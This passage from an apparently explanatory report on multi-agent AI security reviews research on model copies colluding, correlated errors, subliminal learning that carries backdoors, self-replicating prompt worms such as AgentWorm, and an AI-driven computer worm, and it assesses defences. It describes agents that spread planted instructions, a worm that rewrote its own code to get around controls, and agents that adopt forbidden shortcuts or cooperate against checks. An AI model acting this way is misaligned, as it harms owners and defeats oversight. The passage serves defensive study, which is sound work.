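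These results suggest that isolation hinders copies more when they need to divide up work than when they need to make the same choice. OpenAI's agents used their message board to assign each other tasks, and isolated copies of the small models would have found it hard to split up tasks without one. But copies of the two larger models did much better at choosing differently, so owners shouldn't count on this weakness lasting.

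One of the seven games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An owner sets up a similar game by having two copies inspect each other's work and rewarding each for reporting the other's faults. This works only if the copies betray each other. Luna scored roughly a half, so its copies often didn't, although each was prompted to maximise its own reward. The copies knew they faced the same model, so an owner might get better inspections by hiding whose work a checker is examining.

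### The same wrong answer

Using different models seems the natural remedy, and its value depends on how differently they fail. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

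In the Hugging Face data, having the same developer raised two models' agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Both effects are small compared with the average agreement of 42 per cent, so most of the agreement remains when the models come from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more when they made errors. An owner who wants checkers that are both accurate and different from one another therefore has to compromise between the two.

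What matters for the three checkers is the chance that they fail together, which is not quite the same as how often they agree on a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring that chance in a simulation of hiring. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings were independent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every shared rejection was a shared mistake, but the rankings were clearly not independent.

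*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested were marked wrong on the same 160 questions, out of more than 12,000. Even if each model got half of all questions wrong, 37 models with independent errors would all miss only about one question in 137 billion. However, some of the test's official answers were wrong, and on those questions the models agreed because they were right.

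A majority vote can do worse than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model answered 90.5 per cent of questions correctly, while a vote among 15 models got only 84.3 per cent right. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

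That last figure is of little use for exam questions, because nobody knows in advance which model to believe. It is more useful for a security check, which can stop an order whenever any checker objects, but this causes false alarms. If each of 15 checkers independently objects to 2 per cent of good orders, together they will stop 26 per cent of them. The manufacturer might accept that for a few very large orders and have a person review each alarm, but not for every small order.

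### Traits that pass through training data

Isolated systems can also influence each other before they run, because developers often train one model on text that another has written. In 2025, researchers discovered that this training can pass on traits that the text never mentions, which they called subliminal learning. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports on the study, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student" on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent otherwise. Violent tendencies also passed to students through data that made no reference to violence.

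Skills can also pass from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in words, then had it answer ordinary instructions. A student model trained on those answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points. In a second version of the experiment, the improvement was 32.5 points, to 59.8 per cent. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, would be far more useful to an attacker than a preference for owls, and the paper reports that they transfer too.

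In the original experiments, the trait passed only if teacher and student had the same base model, meaning the same weights before the extra training. A mathematical argument in the 2025 study suggests why. When a student with the teacher's starting weights learns to imitate the teacher's output on any subject, its weights move in roughly the same direction as the teacher's did. Training on the same output moves the weights in a different direction if the student started from different ones. *Beyond Owls* found the same limit. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent at counting letters, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control.

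Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer can occur without a shared base, though it is much weaker. They trained small student models on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and control models on numbers from teachers without the preference. They then counted how many students favoured the animal more than every control did.

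| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data (Pythia) | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Different versions of the same model are still too similar. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two variants of OLMo-3, one trained to reason at length. The signal in one variant's numbers also carried over to the other, though more weakly, but it did not carry over between model families.

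Researchers disagree about how much the effect matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that needs relatively little computing power because it leaves a model's weights fixed and adds a small set of adjustable numbers. In their experiments the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded when the student's standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, confirm part of this. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student whose weights were all adjustable named the cat 3 per cent of the time, while a student with the smallest LoRA add-on did so 87 per cent of the time. But they also found that full training can pass on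 the trait if the developer uses far more data, and Tang and colleagues achieved transfer through full training in a small model. The effect is therefore not confined to LoRA, although the need for matching instructions may still limit it in practice.

The teacher's preference for owls or cats often came from a single instruction in its prompt, which would normally have no effect after the conversation ended. A hijacked agent also acts on an instruction planted in its context. If the manufacturer trained its next purchasing agents on a hijacked agent's order records, the hijacking might leave a trace in the new weights, even if the planted instruction appeared nowhere in the records. This is a conjecture, and the experiments used thousands of examples that all came from a biased teacher. But the manufacturer can easily take the precaution of leaving out the records of any agent it suspects.

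Cleaning the records instead would be less reliable. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers removed every explicit reference to the teacher's bias from ordinary prose. None of the tested defences reliably removed or detected the bias, even when the defender knew what to look for. Jürß and Liò's own detector looks for topics that are more prominent in the text than in clean text. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 when they knew the teacher model and 0.46 when they didn't. Biases in prose can also pass between unrelated models, and Feng and colleagues think this happens because the text keeps faint hints of the subject. Using a different base model therefore protects much better against traits in numbers than against traits in prose.

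### What different models buy

Suppose the manufacturer replaces its forty identical agents with four groups of ten, each on a different model, and that any given attack has a 20 per cent chance of working on each model. With one model, the manufacturer has a 20 per cent chance of losing all forty agents. With four models that fail independently, it has a 0.16 per cent chance of losing all forty, but a 59 per cent chance of losing at least one group, because the attack has four chances to succeed. The expected loss is eight agents either way. Using different models therefore makes a total loss much rarer and smaller losses more common. This is an improvement only if the company can contain and survive a small loss, so it would not be one if a single group had access to every bank account.

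If half of each model's failures had a shared cause, the chance of losing all forty would be about 10 per cent instead of 0.16 per cent. One likely cause is overlapping training data. Developers train their models on much the same public text, and some train on other models' output, so a misleading pattern in that text can reach all of them. This would explain why Kim and colleagues found that good models from different companies make similar mistakes. Their study doesn't prove it, because they compared companies, architectures and accuracy but not training data.

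None of these error studies tested attacks. An attack that exploits a quirk of one model's weights may well fail on another, so diversity may protect against such attacks better than the exam results suggest. But an attacker that adapts can still attack the models one by one, as the attack agent described earlier did when it extracted secrets from models made by three companies.

A checker that isn't a language model shares fewer causes of failure with one that is. The manufacturer could use one AI checker together with a clerk who telephones the supplier and a program that rejects any price more than 20 per cent above last year's. The program would miss many frauds that a model would catch, but no wording in a price list could make it ignore its limit.

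### Drexler's argument on collusion

Checkers might also fail deliberately, if they are hostile and want to help each other deceive their owner. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that an owner can readily prevent such collusion, although critics of using AI systems to supervise one another often assume that very capable ones would collude. His argument concerns "oracles", AI systems that answer questions but don't act on their own. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from that report, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested superintelligence.

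His answer is for the owner to put the same question to several oracles with different training, knowledge and roles, and to keep them apart. A false answer works only if the other oracles support it, but an oracle considering a lie can't consult them and doesn't know what they have learned. If the owner also rewards whichever oracle exposes an error, each has a reason to tell the truth. The owner has to prevent the conditions that would let the oracles unite, but doesn't need to trust any one of them.

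Schelling's focal points support this argument in one respect. A question can have thousands of false answers but only one true one, so oracles that can't talk to each other will agree on the truth more easily than on any particular lie. This advantage disappears with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a design is safe, because there is only one false answer and oracles that lie will all give it without coordinating. An owner should therefore ask questions with many possible answers, such as the load at which a shelf bracket will break. Even then, the studies of errors show that models often converge on the same wrong answer, so some lies may also be focal points.

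A common objection is that sufficiently intelligent systems could cooperate against their owner without communicating, because each could work out that the others reason as it does and that they would all gain by cooperating. Drexler's defenders reply that this is an unproven claim about "smart entities" in general and shouldn't be enough to rule out a promising method. Critics answer that nobody should expect a formal proof, since some possible groups of superintelligences would collude and others would not. If so, the dispute is about which kind of group an owner can build.

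The evidence on copies of one model favours the critics. Sinishaw and colleagues' copies cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma without exchanging messages, although they had no owner to deceive and nothing to hide. But Drexler's case depends on diversity, and nobody has run a comparable test on a large group of different models that have different information and are rewarded for exposing lies. Some people who find his argument convincing still expect it to fail for two very capable systems that simply argue against each other, and think it needs a large group and careful design.

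The OpenAI incident suggests that using different models may not be enough to stop agents from acting together. About 5 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a different model from the rest. However, the agents could exchange messages and both models came from the same company, which violated two of Drexler's conditions. An owner who wanted to meet those conditions would have to buy models from competing developers, give each its own sources of information, and keep one model's answers out of another's training data.

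## How compromise spreads between AI agents, and what separation stops

Most owners can't keep their agents as far apart as Drexler's oracles, because the agents have to pass work to each other. That lets a hijacked agent relay an attack to its peers. A planted instruction that makes each agent pass it on is called a self-replicating prompt.

### How a prompt copies itself

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) divides the spread of a compromise into five steps. The attacker puts text where an agent will read it, such as a shared chat or a document. The agent saves the text, or a summary of it, in a file it keeps, such as a task list. Later, the agent's software loads that file into the model's input, often on a schedule and without anyone asking. The model acts on the text and sends out a message that contains it. Another agent reads the message, and the cycle repeats.

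If the manufacturer's purchasing agents share a log, for example, a line planted in a cardboard supplier's price list could end up in the notes of the agent that buys screws, even though that agent has never dealt with the supplier.

None of this requires a software flaw, because each agent uses only permissions it already has. Zha and Wang argue that reading a file is more dangerous than writing to one for AI agents, since whatever the model reads can change what it decides to do next. Security staff usually worry most about who can write to a file. In Zha and Wang's tests, an infection passed through three hops between agents built on different software without being adapted to each product. An owner therefore can't rely on a mixture of agent software to stop the spread.

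### From e-mail assistants to a working product

Attacks from 2024 showed that compromise can spread from one AI agent to another. Morris II, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, spread among AI e-mail assistants that searched old messages when drafting new ones. An assistant that retrieved an infected message could copy the planted text into its reply. Agent Smith used a doctored picture, which started in one simulated agent's memory and passed to others as the agents talked in pairs.

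*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested teams of agents that pass work down a line. The first agent read a document with a planted instruction, and the others refined its output. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, an instruction that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent. A self-replicating one continued down the line, though it succeeded about 20 per cent less often than when every agent saw all of them. Limiting which messages agents can see therefore works much better against ordinary prompt injections than against self-replicating ones.

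GPT-4o ignored the planted text more often than the older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But when GPT-4o didn't ignore the text, it copied and followed the text more accurately, so the infection was more successful overall against GPT-4o.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The infection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town in 4.7 turns and all 50 in the largest in about 10.7. If each agent has one conversation per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so even an infection that spread in every conversation would need six turns to reach all 50. The spread slowed towards the end, when infected agents mostly met other infected agents. When the planted text did not try to make agents rate it as an important memory, they soon stopped recalling it and the infection died out.

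Researchers built small systems for these experiments, but Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked an unmodified product, the open-source agent program OpenClaw, which has more than 40,000 active instances. An OpenClaw agent reads a file of standing instructions each time it starts, and can also edit that file. In the attack, first called ClawWorm, an infected agent persuades another to add the attacker's text to its own instruction file. The second agent then follows the text each time it starts and passes it on in group chats.

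The researchers ran 2,250 trials on a private network, using five models, three routes of infection and three kinds of harmful task. In 63 per cent of the trials, the target saved the text, carried out the task after a restart and passed the text on. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent for Minimax-M2.5. The most successful route, at 82 per cent, was an infected add-on from the product's marketplace. An infected agent could try each target up to three times, which raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54 to 78 per cent.

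In 90 further runs, Zhang and colleagues followed the infection for up to five hops. It averaged 4.8 hops when it spread through an add-on, because every agent installed an identical file. When the agents had to repeat the text themselves, the wording grew vaguer each time, so the average fell to 3.0 hops.

### Which barriers stopped AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues found that adding warnings to the agents' instructions helped only partly. On four of the models, the most specific warning lowered the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 per cent. Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped all the harmful tasks, but the agents still passed the text on in 70 per cent of trials, so an owner who checked only for damage would have missed the spread.

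OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the infection in every trial. It confines an agent's changes to a temporary copy of its files, including its standing instructions, and discards those changes when the session ends. The infection fails because it needs a permanent change to a file. The researchers checked for spread in a new conversation, so the sandbox might not stop text that infects a peer within a single session, as it did in Lee and Tiwari's lines of agents.

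Few OpenClaw owners seem to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw settings files on GitHub, and none had it switched on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the sandbox is also off by default.

Zha and Wang propose a narrower barrier that lets agents keep their files. Ordinary software labels any text that comes from outside and keeps the label when the agent saves the text. The software then prevents the agent from loading labelled text while the agent has access to powerful tools. They prove that this stops infections from spreading through saved files, provided the software never loses a label. Labels are hardest to keep when the agent summarises text, because a summary may preserve the attacker's meaning in entirely new words.

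An infection can spread without looking like an attack. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes goals and ideas that spread between agents through open persuasion and survive in the files the agents leave behind. They did not spread to agents given an explicit warning about self-propagating ideas, so warnings may work better against persuasion than they did against AgentWorm. "Thought Virus", also from 2026, is a name for a less visible kind of spread. *Mind Viruses* mentions a study in which an infected agent shifted the dispositions of the agents it talked to through subliminal learning, without either side noticing. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would not catch such messages.

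### A worm that attacks computers

A self-replicating prompt can infect only AI agents, but an AI-driven worm can attack any vulnerable computer, even one that runs no AI, because the AI is part of the attacker. Sandboxed instructions and message filters do little against such a worm. Computer owners need patches, good passwords and limits on which machines can connect to each other.

Guan and colleagues tested their worm in 15 runs of seven days each. Each run started on one machine in an isolated network with 33 virtual computers, including Linux and Windows servers and small connected devices. On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 of the 33 computers and installed working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the 33. The longest chains contained seven generations of copies.

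Only 44 per cent of single attempts gave the worm administrator access, mainly because the model was small enough to run on one graphics processor and often wrote faulty attack code. But other copies could try again. If attempts were independent, there would be an 82 per cent chance that at least one of three would succeed. The worm also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three extra machines whose flaws had become public only after the model was trained. It got the details from published descriptions, so owners may have only days to install a patch.

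In their paper, the researchers omitted most of the worm's tools, parts of its decision procedure and other details that would help someone rebuild it. They also gave the worm no way to hide its activity or erase its traces.

The network was deliberately easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none ran active defences, and each could reach all the others. The result therefore can't show how far the worm would spread among mostly patched machines, or how soon a defender would stop it. The speed is uncertain too, because the copies used a shared pool of graphics processors instead of captured ones. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on captured hardware in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

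Even with the shared pool, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because it needed hundreds of model calls for each target. At that speed, staff who check their network daily would have time to disconnect the infected part, though faster models would shorten that time.

The experiment's isolation held. Guan and colleagues had placed the controls outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't change them. This turned out to be necessary because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around controls inside a machine.

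### When an outbreak sustains itself

A simple model of infectious disease shows when either kind of worm will keep spreading. Suppose that an infected agent contacts k others per round, each contact passes on the infection with probability p, and the owner cleans each infected agent with probability c per round. An agent then stays infected for an average of 1/c rounds. Early in the outbreak, when almost every contact is with a healthy agent, it infects an average of kp/c others. This average is the reproduction number, R. The outbreak can sustain itself if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

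With five contacts per cycle, a 30 per cent chance of infection and a 50 per cent chance of cleanup, R is 5 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 3. As the infection spreads, more contacts are with agents that already have it, so new infections slow down before every agent is infected. When a share i of the agents is infected, each infected agent causes kp(1 − i) new infections per cycle. The outbreak levels off when this equals c, which gives i = 1 − 1/R. For R = 3, two thirds of the agents are then infected at any time, or about 27 of the manufacturer's forty. Which agents are infected keeps changing, because an agent can catch the infection again after cleanup.

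With one contact per cycle instead of five, R is 0.6, so an outbreak that starts with one agent infects an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents, including the first. The manufacturer could also get R below 1 by reducing the chance of infection to less than 10 per cent. Better cleanup alone would not be enough, because R would still be 1.5 even if the manufacturer cleaned every infected agent in every cycle.

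### AgentWorm's projection

Zhang and colleagues used a similar model to project how their infection would spread through 40,000 agents with five contacts each per cycle. They took the chance of infection from their trials. If owners cleaned 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, 95 to 97 per cent would stay infected, depending on the model. If they cleaned 50 per cent, 37 to 58 per cent would stay infected. The researchers conclude that sandboxes can contain the outbreak but frequent cleanup alone can't.

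Their formula differs from the simple one in how it treats new infections. In the simple model, the owner cleans only agents that were already infected when the cycle began, so the number of infected agents initially grows by a factor of 1 + kp − c. In theirs, the cleanup also catches agents infected during the same cycle, and the factor is (1 + kp)(1 − c). The difference has a large effect on the results:

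| Contacts (k) | Chance of infection (p) | Cleanup (c) | R = kp/c | Share infected, simple model | Share infected, AgentWorm's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3 | 67% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.40 (Kimi-K2.5) | 0.05 | 40 | 98% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.40 (Kimi-K2.5) | 0.50 | 4 | 75% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.84 (Minimax-M2.5) | 0.50 | 8.4 | 88% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.63 (all five models) | 0.50 | 1.26 | 21% | 0% |

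In the last row, one formula predicts that the outbreak survives and the other predicts that it dies out. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but under both formulas, fewer contacts and faster cleanup reduce the spread.

AgentWorm's own formula doesn't fully support the claim that cleanup can't contain the outbreak. With one contact per cycle, cleaning 50 per cent of infected agents per cycle ends the outbreak, as the paper's graph shows. With five contacts, owners could end it by cleaning between 67 and 81 per cent per cycle, depending on the model. The claim does hold for five contacts in the simple model, where R would be at least 2 even with complete cleanup.

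The amount of cleanup in each cycle depends on how long the cycle lasts, which the paper doesn't specify. If agents talk every minute and staff inspect them once a day, almost no cleanup happens within a cycle. An automatic check after every conversation could clean up far more, if it recognised the infection.

The claim about sandboxes has better support. The success rates, the five-hop chains and the sandbox result were measured on real software, while the infection levels among 40,000 agents were calculated. The sandbox prevents infection, which reduces p to zero, so R is zero however many contacts the agents have. Sandboxes can end an outbreak even if some owners don't use them. If R is 3 and sandboxes protect a random two thirds of the agents, only a third of contacts can cause an infection, so R falls to 1, and any wider use would end the outbreak.

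The measured chance of infection may not apply outside the laboratory either. The test agents had default settings, and no people or unrelated messages interrupted the attack, so real infections would probably succeed less often. But the figure is also too low in one respect, because the researchers counted a success only if the target carried out the harmful task, which the infection doesn't need in order to spread. Kimi-K2.5 passed the text on in 55 per cent of trials, but only 40 per cent counted as successes.

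Matsuoka (2026) reviewed the public evidence up to early August 2026 in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. He accepts that Morris II and AgentWorm both work as attacks under controlled conditions, but he does not accept either as proof of an uncontrolled outbreak on the internet.

### Mutation and recovery

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, describe how an outbreak could begin without an attacker, through an "accidental mutation" in which an agent doing ordinary work hits on a forbidden shortcut. Other agents then read about the shortcut and adopt it. This changes only the contents of the agents' working memories, not the model's weights.

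Even a rare mutation becomes likely in a large group. If each decision has probability q of producing a mutation, the chance of at least one in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − q)^M. If q is 1 in 100,000 (an invented figure), 1,200 agents that make 100 decisions each have a 70 per cent chance of producing at least one mutation.

Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents take a forbidden action that another agent has begun. They wrote 20 scenarios and used a modified model to produce records of unfinished work, each ending just before the forbidden action. They gave a record to a fresh agent and told it to continue. Agents running on four models took the forbidden action in 0 to 5 per cent of ordinary tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent of cases after inheriting such a record. One DeepSeek model took the action 40 per cent of the time when the researchers asked for it directly and 85 per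 cent of the time when it inherited the unfinished work.

The result suggests one way individually safe agents could form an unsafe group. But each model attempted each scenario only once per condition, and an ordinary rate of 0 in 20 could reflect a true rate of nearly 14 per cent. The test also covered only one handover. Wu and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated an outbreak, and they offer their account as a possible explanation of the OpenAI incident, not a reconstruction.

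An infected agent may recover, either because it recognises its mistake and stops or because its owner resets it. Recovery leaves it less time to infect others, but it can be infected again. The experiment can't be used to estimate a recovery rate, because some agents that did no harm had run out of time or left the task unfinished.

Mutation and spread also need different remedies. If a developer trains its model to misbehave half as often, outbreaks will start about half as often, but each one can still grow as large as before, because R depends on contacts, adoption and recovery.

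### Segments and leaks

Segmentation means dividing systems into groups with guarded boundaries. If the manufacturer splits its forty purchasing agents into four groups of ten with no contact between groups, an infection that starts in one group can reach at most ten agents. This limit holds even if the infection always succeeds and nobody notices it, though R may still be 3 inside the group. Guan and colleagues tested their worm on a network without such boundaries, and recommend them as a defence against it.

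The limit applies only to spread from agent to agent. If all four groups install the same poisoned add-on, or copies of one model read the same hostile price list, the attack can reach all forty agents without crossing a boundary. Matsuoka cites a survey of 98,380 public add-ons for AI agents that confirmed 157 as malicious. An owner can reduce this risk by updating one group first and the others later, although a dormant instruction might stay inactive until every group has installed it.

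Boundaries can also leak without the owner's knowledge. Wu and colleagues examined software that developers use to test agents in parallel. One program, mini-SWE-agent, ran its agents in separate containers but connected them to the same default network. The researchers passed three new pieces of data from one container to another, and the transfer failed once they switched off the receiver's network. Another program, Harbor, gave each run its own network, and a direct attempt to reach one run from another failed.

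A leak between two groups of agents can sustain an outbreak that would die out in either group alone. Suppose each infected agent infects an average of 0.6 others in its own group and 0.5 in the neighbouring group. Without the leak, R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, would be 0.6, and the outbreak would die out because R is below 1. With the leak, R is 1.1, because infections that cross the boundary cause others that cross back. Matsuoka gives a similar example with two unequal groups. Each has an R below 1 alone, but the leak between them raises the combined R to 1.092. Outside isolation and limits on what agents can store reduce it to 0.381. Both examples use assumed values, not measurements.

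Blocking infection in one direction is enough to break this feedback. If agents in the first group can infect the second but not the other way round, the combined R in the simpler example falls back to 0.6, although some infections will still reach the second group. The manufacturer could, for example, let its experimental agents read reports from its purchasing agents, as long as nothing the experimental agents write reaches the purchasing agents.

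If R is already above 1 inside a group, a small leak mainly affects how soon the infection reaches the next group. Suppose seven of ten agents stay infected and each has a 1 per cent chance per cycle of infecting an agent across the boundary. On average, the infection will cross after about 15 cycles, which gives the owner that much time to notice it.

### Highly connected agents

An average number of contacts can understate the risk of an outbreak when one agent has many more contacts than the rest. Suppose that the forty purchasing agents never contact each other, but each exchanges messages with one coordinating agent in every cycle. An infected purchasing agent has a 30 per cent chance per cycle of infecting the coordinator, which will then infect about 12 purchasing agents in its first cycle after infection. The earlier formula gives an R of only 0.6, which suggests that an outbreak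 will die out, because it uses the single contact that each purchasing agent has and leaves out the coordinator's forty.

An agent with many contacts is more likely to catch an infection and can pass it to more agents. AgentWorm's projection leaves out this danger because it assumes that all agents have about the same number of contacts. Shared services can spread things in the same way, as OpenAI's package server did with messages and OpenClaw's marketplace did with infected add-ons.

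The owner should therefore protect the most connected agents first. The manufacturer could run its coordinator in the strictest sandbox, or replace it with ordinary software that adds up orders and can't follow instructions in them. It could also give each group its own coordinator, so an infected coordinator reaches ten agents instead of forty.

### Quarantine

Unlike segmentation, which is in place beforehand, quarantine cuts off agents after an alarm. Wu and colleagues recommend suspending an infected agent's outgoing messages, withdrawing permission for its pending actions, and isolating or resetting it. They also advise keeping the power to intervene outside the agent's control, as with the logs.

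Restarting an agent may not remove the infection. In all 90 of Zhang and colleagues' test cases, the planted text was still in the agent's file after five restarts. Matsuoka points out that replacing the model doesn't help either if the hostile instruction is in the agent's memory, settings or add-ons. The owner has to rebuild all of these from clean copies, but a recent backup may contain the infection.

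If the manufacturer cleans its agents one by one while they remain in contact, infected agents can reinfect the clean ones. Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies of their worm could retake repaired machines in the same way. Disconnecting the whole group first prevents reinfection during the repair, but the manufacturer also has to fix the original weakness before it reconnects the agents.

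Disconnecting a group of agents stops its useful work, so false alarms do more harm when groups are larger. If all forty purchasing agents were in one group, a mistaken quarantine would halt every negotiation, and staff might wait for stronger evidence while a real infection spread. If the agents were in groups of ten, quarantining one group would interrupt only a quarter of the work, so staff could act on the first credible alarm.

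## Limited contact through filtered messages and proven identity

Segmentation and quarantine determine which agents can exchange messages. An owner can also leave agents in contact but restrict what they send, what a message can cause, and whose messages they accept. Each restriction reduces the danger of contact and usually the benefit too. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* includes this trade-off between security, performance and coordination in its definition of multi-agent security.

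Suppose an attacker has hijacked a cardboard supplier's agent. The hijacked agent sends a manufacturer's purchasing agent a message containing a genuine offer of boxes at 84 cents each with delivery in ten days, a new bank account for the deposit, and a request to forward the message to the manufacturer's other purchasing agents. The manufacturer misses the offer if its agent is fully isolated, but if it allows free contact, it may lose the deposit and then control of its other agents.

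### Fixed message formats

The manufacturer could replace free text with a form. Ordinary software on its server would accept only offers consisting of an item code, a price and a delivery time. The supplier's agent could still offer boxes at 84 cents in ten days. The form has no field for a bank account or a request to forward, so the purchasing agent would never read either.

Restricting messages to a form with no free text stops prompt injections, but a single "remarks" box would let them back in. Ordinary online services have long worked this way. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that they check each request against fixed types and permissions, whereas an AI agent takes its authority from natural-language instructions, which an attacker can imitate.

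A form also limits how much a hijacked agent can leak. With 200 item codes, 10,000 possible prices and 60 possible delivery times, there are 120 million different messages, so each one can carry at most about 27 bits. The 2,000-character message in the earlier comparison of covert channels carried 16,000 bits. An agent would need at least ten messages to smuggle a 256-bit key out through this form, not counting anything it could signal through their timing.

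The form does not stop lies. If the supplier's agent offers boxes that the supplier does not intend to deliver, the false numbers look exactly like true ones. The form also excludes any proposal its designer didn't foresee, such as delivering half the boxes early if the manufacturer accepts recycled board. It therefore suits routine orders much better than negotiations.

### A gateway between agents

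A gateway lets agents write freely but inspects what they write. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, propose giving each agent a "sidecar", a separate program that every message and outside request must pass through. The sidecar allows the message, removes part of it, blocks it, or asks a person to approve it. The rules come from a central system that the agents can't reach. By default, an agent may send nothing. For each task, it receives a permission that specifies the destination, the kind of data and the purpose. The owner can withdraw this permission.

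In the example, the gateway would pass on the offer but remove the new bank details, because the manufacturer accepts such changes only through its accounts department. If the request to forward the message got through, the gateway would still stop the purchasing agent from sending the message to its siblings, since buying cardboard doesn't require writing to them. The gateway can therefore stop an infection from spreading even if it fails to prevent the first hijacking.

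Some messages are harmful only in some contexts. A person's medical details belong in a health app, but not in a request to a restaurant-booking service. Tran and colleagues want the gateway to check who is sending what to whom, about whom and on what terms. Fixed rules would handle the clear cases, and a language model would help with the rest.

A gateway can miss a harmful message that looks routine. If the supplier's agent asks how many boxes the manufacturer has left, a truthful answer reveals how urgently the manufacturer needs more. A fixed rule would probably treat this as an ordinary question about stock. A language model might notice the problem, but the text it inspects can manipulate it.

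Network engineers traditionally object to this kind of design because they think a network should simply carry data and leave decisions to the machines at either end. Tran and colleagues answer that this principle applies only if those machines can do the job completely, and an agent that an attacker can manipulate can't reliably prevent its own leaks. This is a good reply, but it depends on all traffic going through the gateway, and the OpenAI incident shows how easily an owner can overlook a route. Tran and colleagues offer the architecture as a reference design to guide research, so how well it would work in a company hasn't yet been measured.

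Blocking only the harmful actions can leave an infected agent in place, as in the AgentWorm tests. Matsuoka compares such an agent to an "asymptomatic carrier", which could become harmful if its owner later gave it more permissions.

Gateways are harder to coordinate between companies. Ko, Jeong and colleagues note in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (2025) that legal and privacy rules can prevent companies from pooling their records, so each sees only part of an attack. Agents could also hide messages in documents that a gateway has to let through, such as invoices.

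### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

The manufacturer could instead let the purchasing agent read the whole message but prevent outside text from controlling sensitive actions. Whenever the agent requests a payment, for example, ordinary software could take the account number from the company's own supplier records and ignore any number the agent provides. Even if the supplier's agent convinced the purchasing agent to use a new account, the deposit would still go to the old one.

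This rule stops payments from being diverted, but the hijacked supplier could still persuade the purchasing agent to make a bad choice that the manufacturer permits. For example, if the supplier's message falsely claimed that a rival was bankrupt, the agent might place an overpriced order with the hijacked supplier.

Rules of this kind are easy to write for a bank account, which never needs to come from a message, but harder to write for a quantity or a choice of supplier, which properly depends on what suppliers write. The labels that Zha and Wang proposed for text saved in files have the same problem. Ko and colleagues explain that a language model mixes all its inputs, so nobody can trace which parts of its output came from which source. To be safe, software would have to treat everything the model writes after reading outside text as untrusted. Almost all of the agent's work would soon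 be labelled untrusted, and the agent could do little without a person's approval.

The manufacturer could reduce this problem by dividing the work between two instances. The first would read the supplier's message and report the offer on a fixed form, but would have no tools. The second would have the tools but see only the form. If the message hijacked the first instance, that instance could still enter a false price, but it couldn't pass on the planted instruction.

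### Proof of what software a peer runs

These restrictions don't let the manufacturer verify that it is dealing with the supplier's real agent. A digital signature can prove who sent a message. Attestation provides cryptographic proof of which software is running on the sender's machine.

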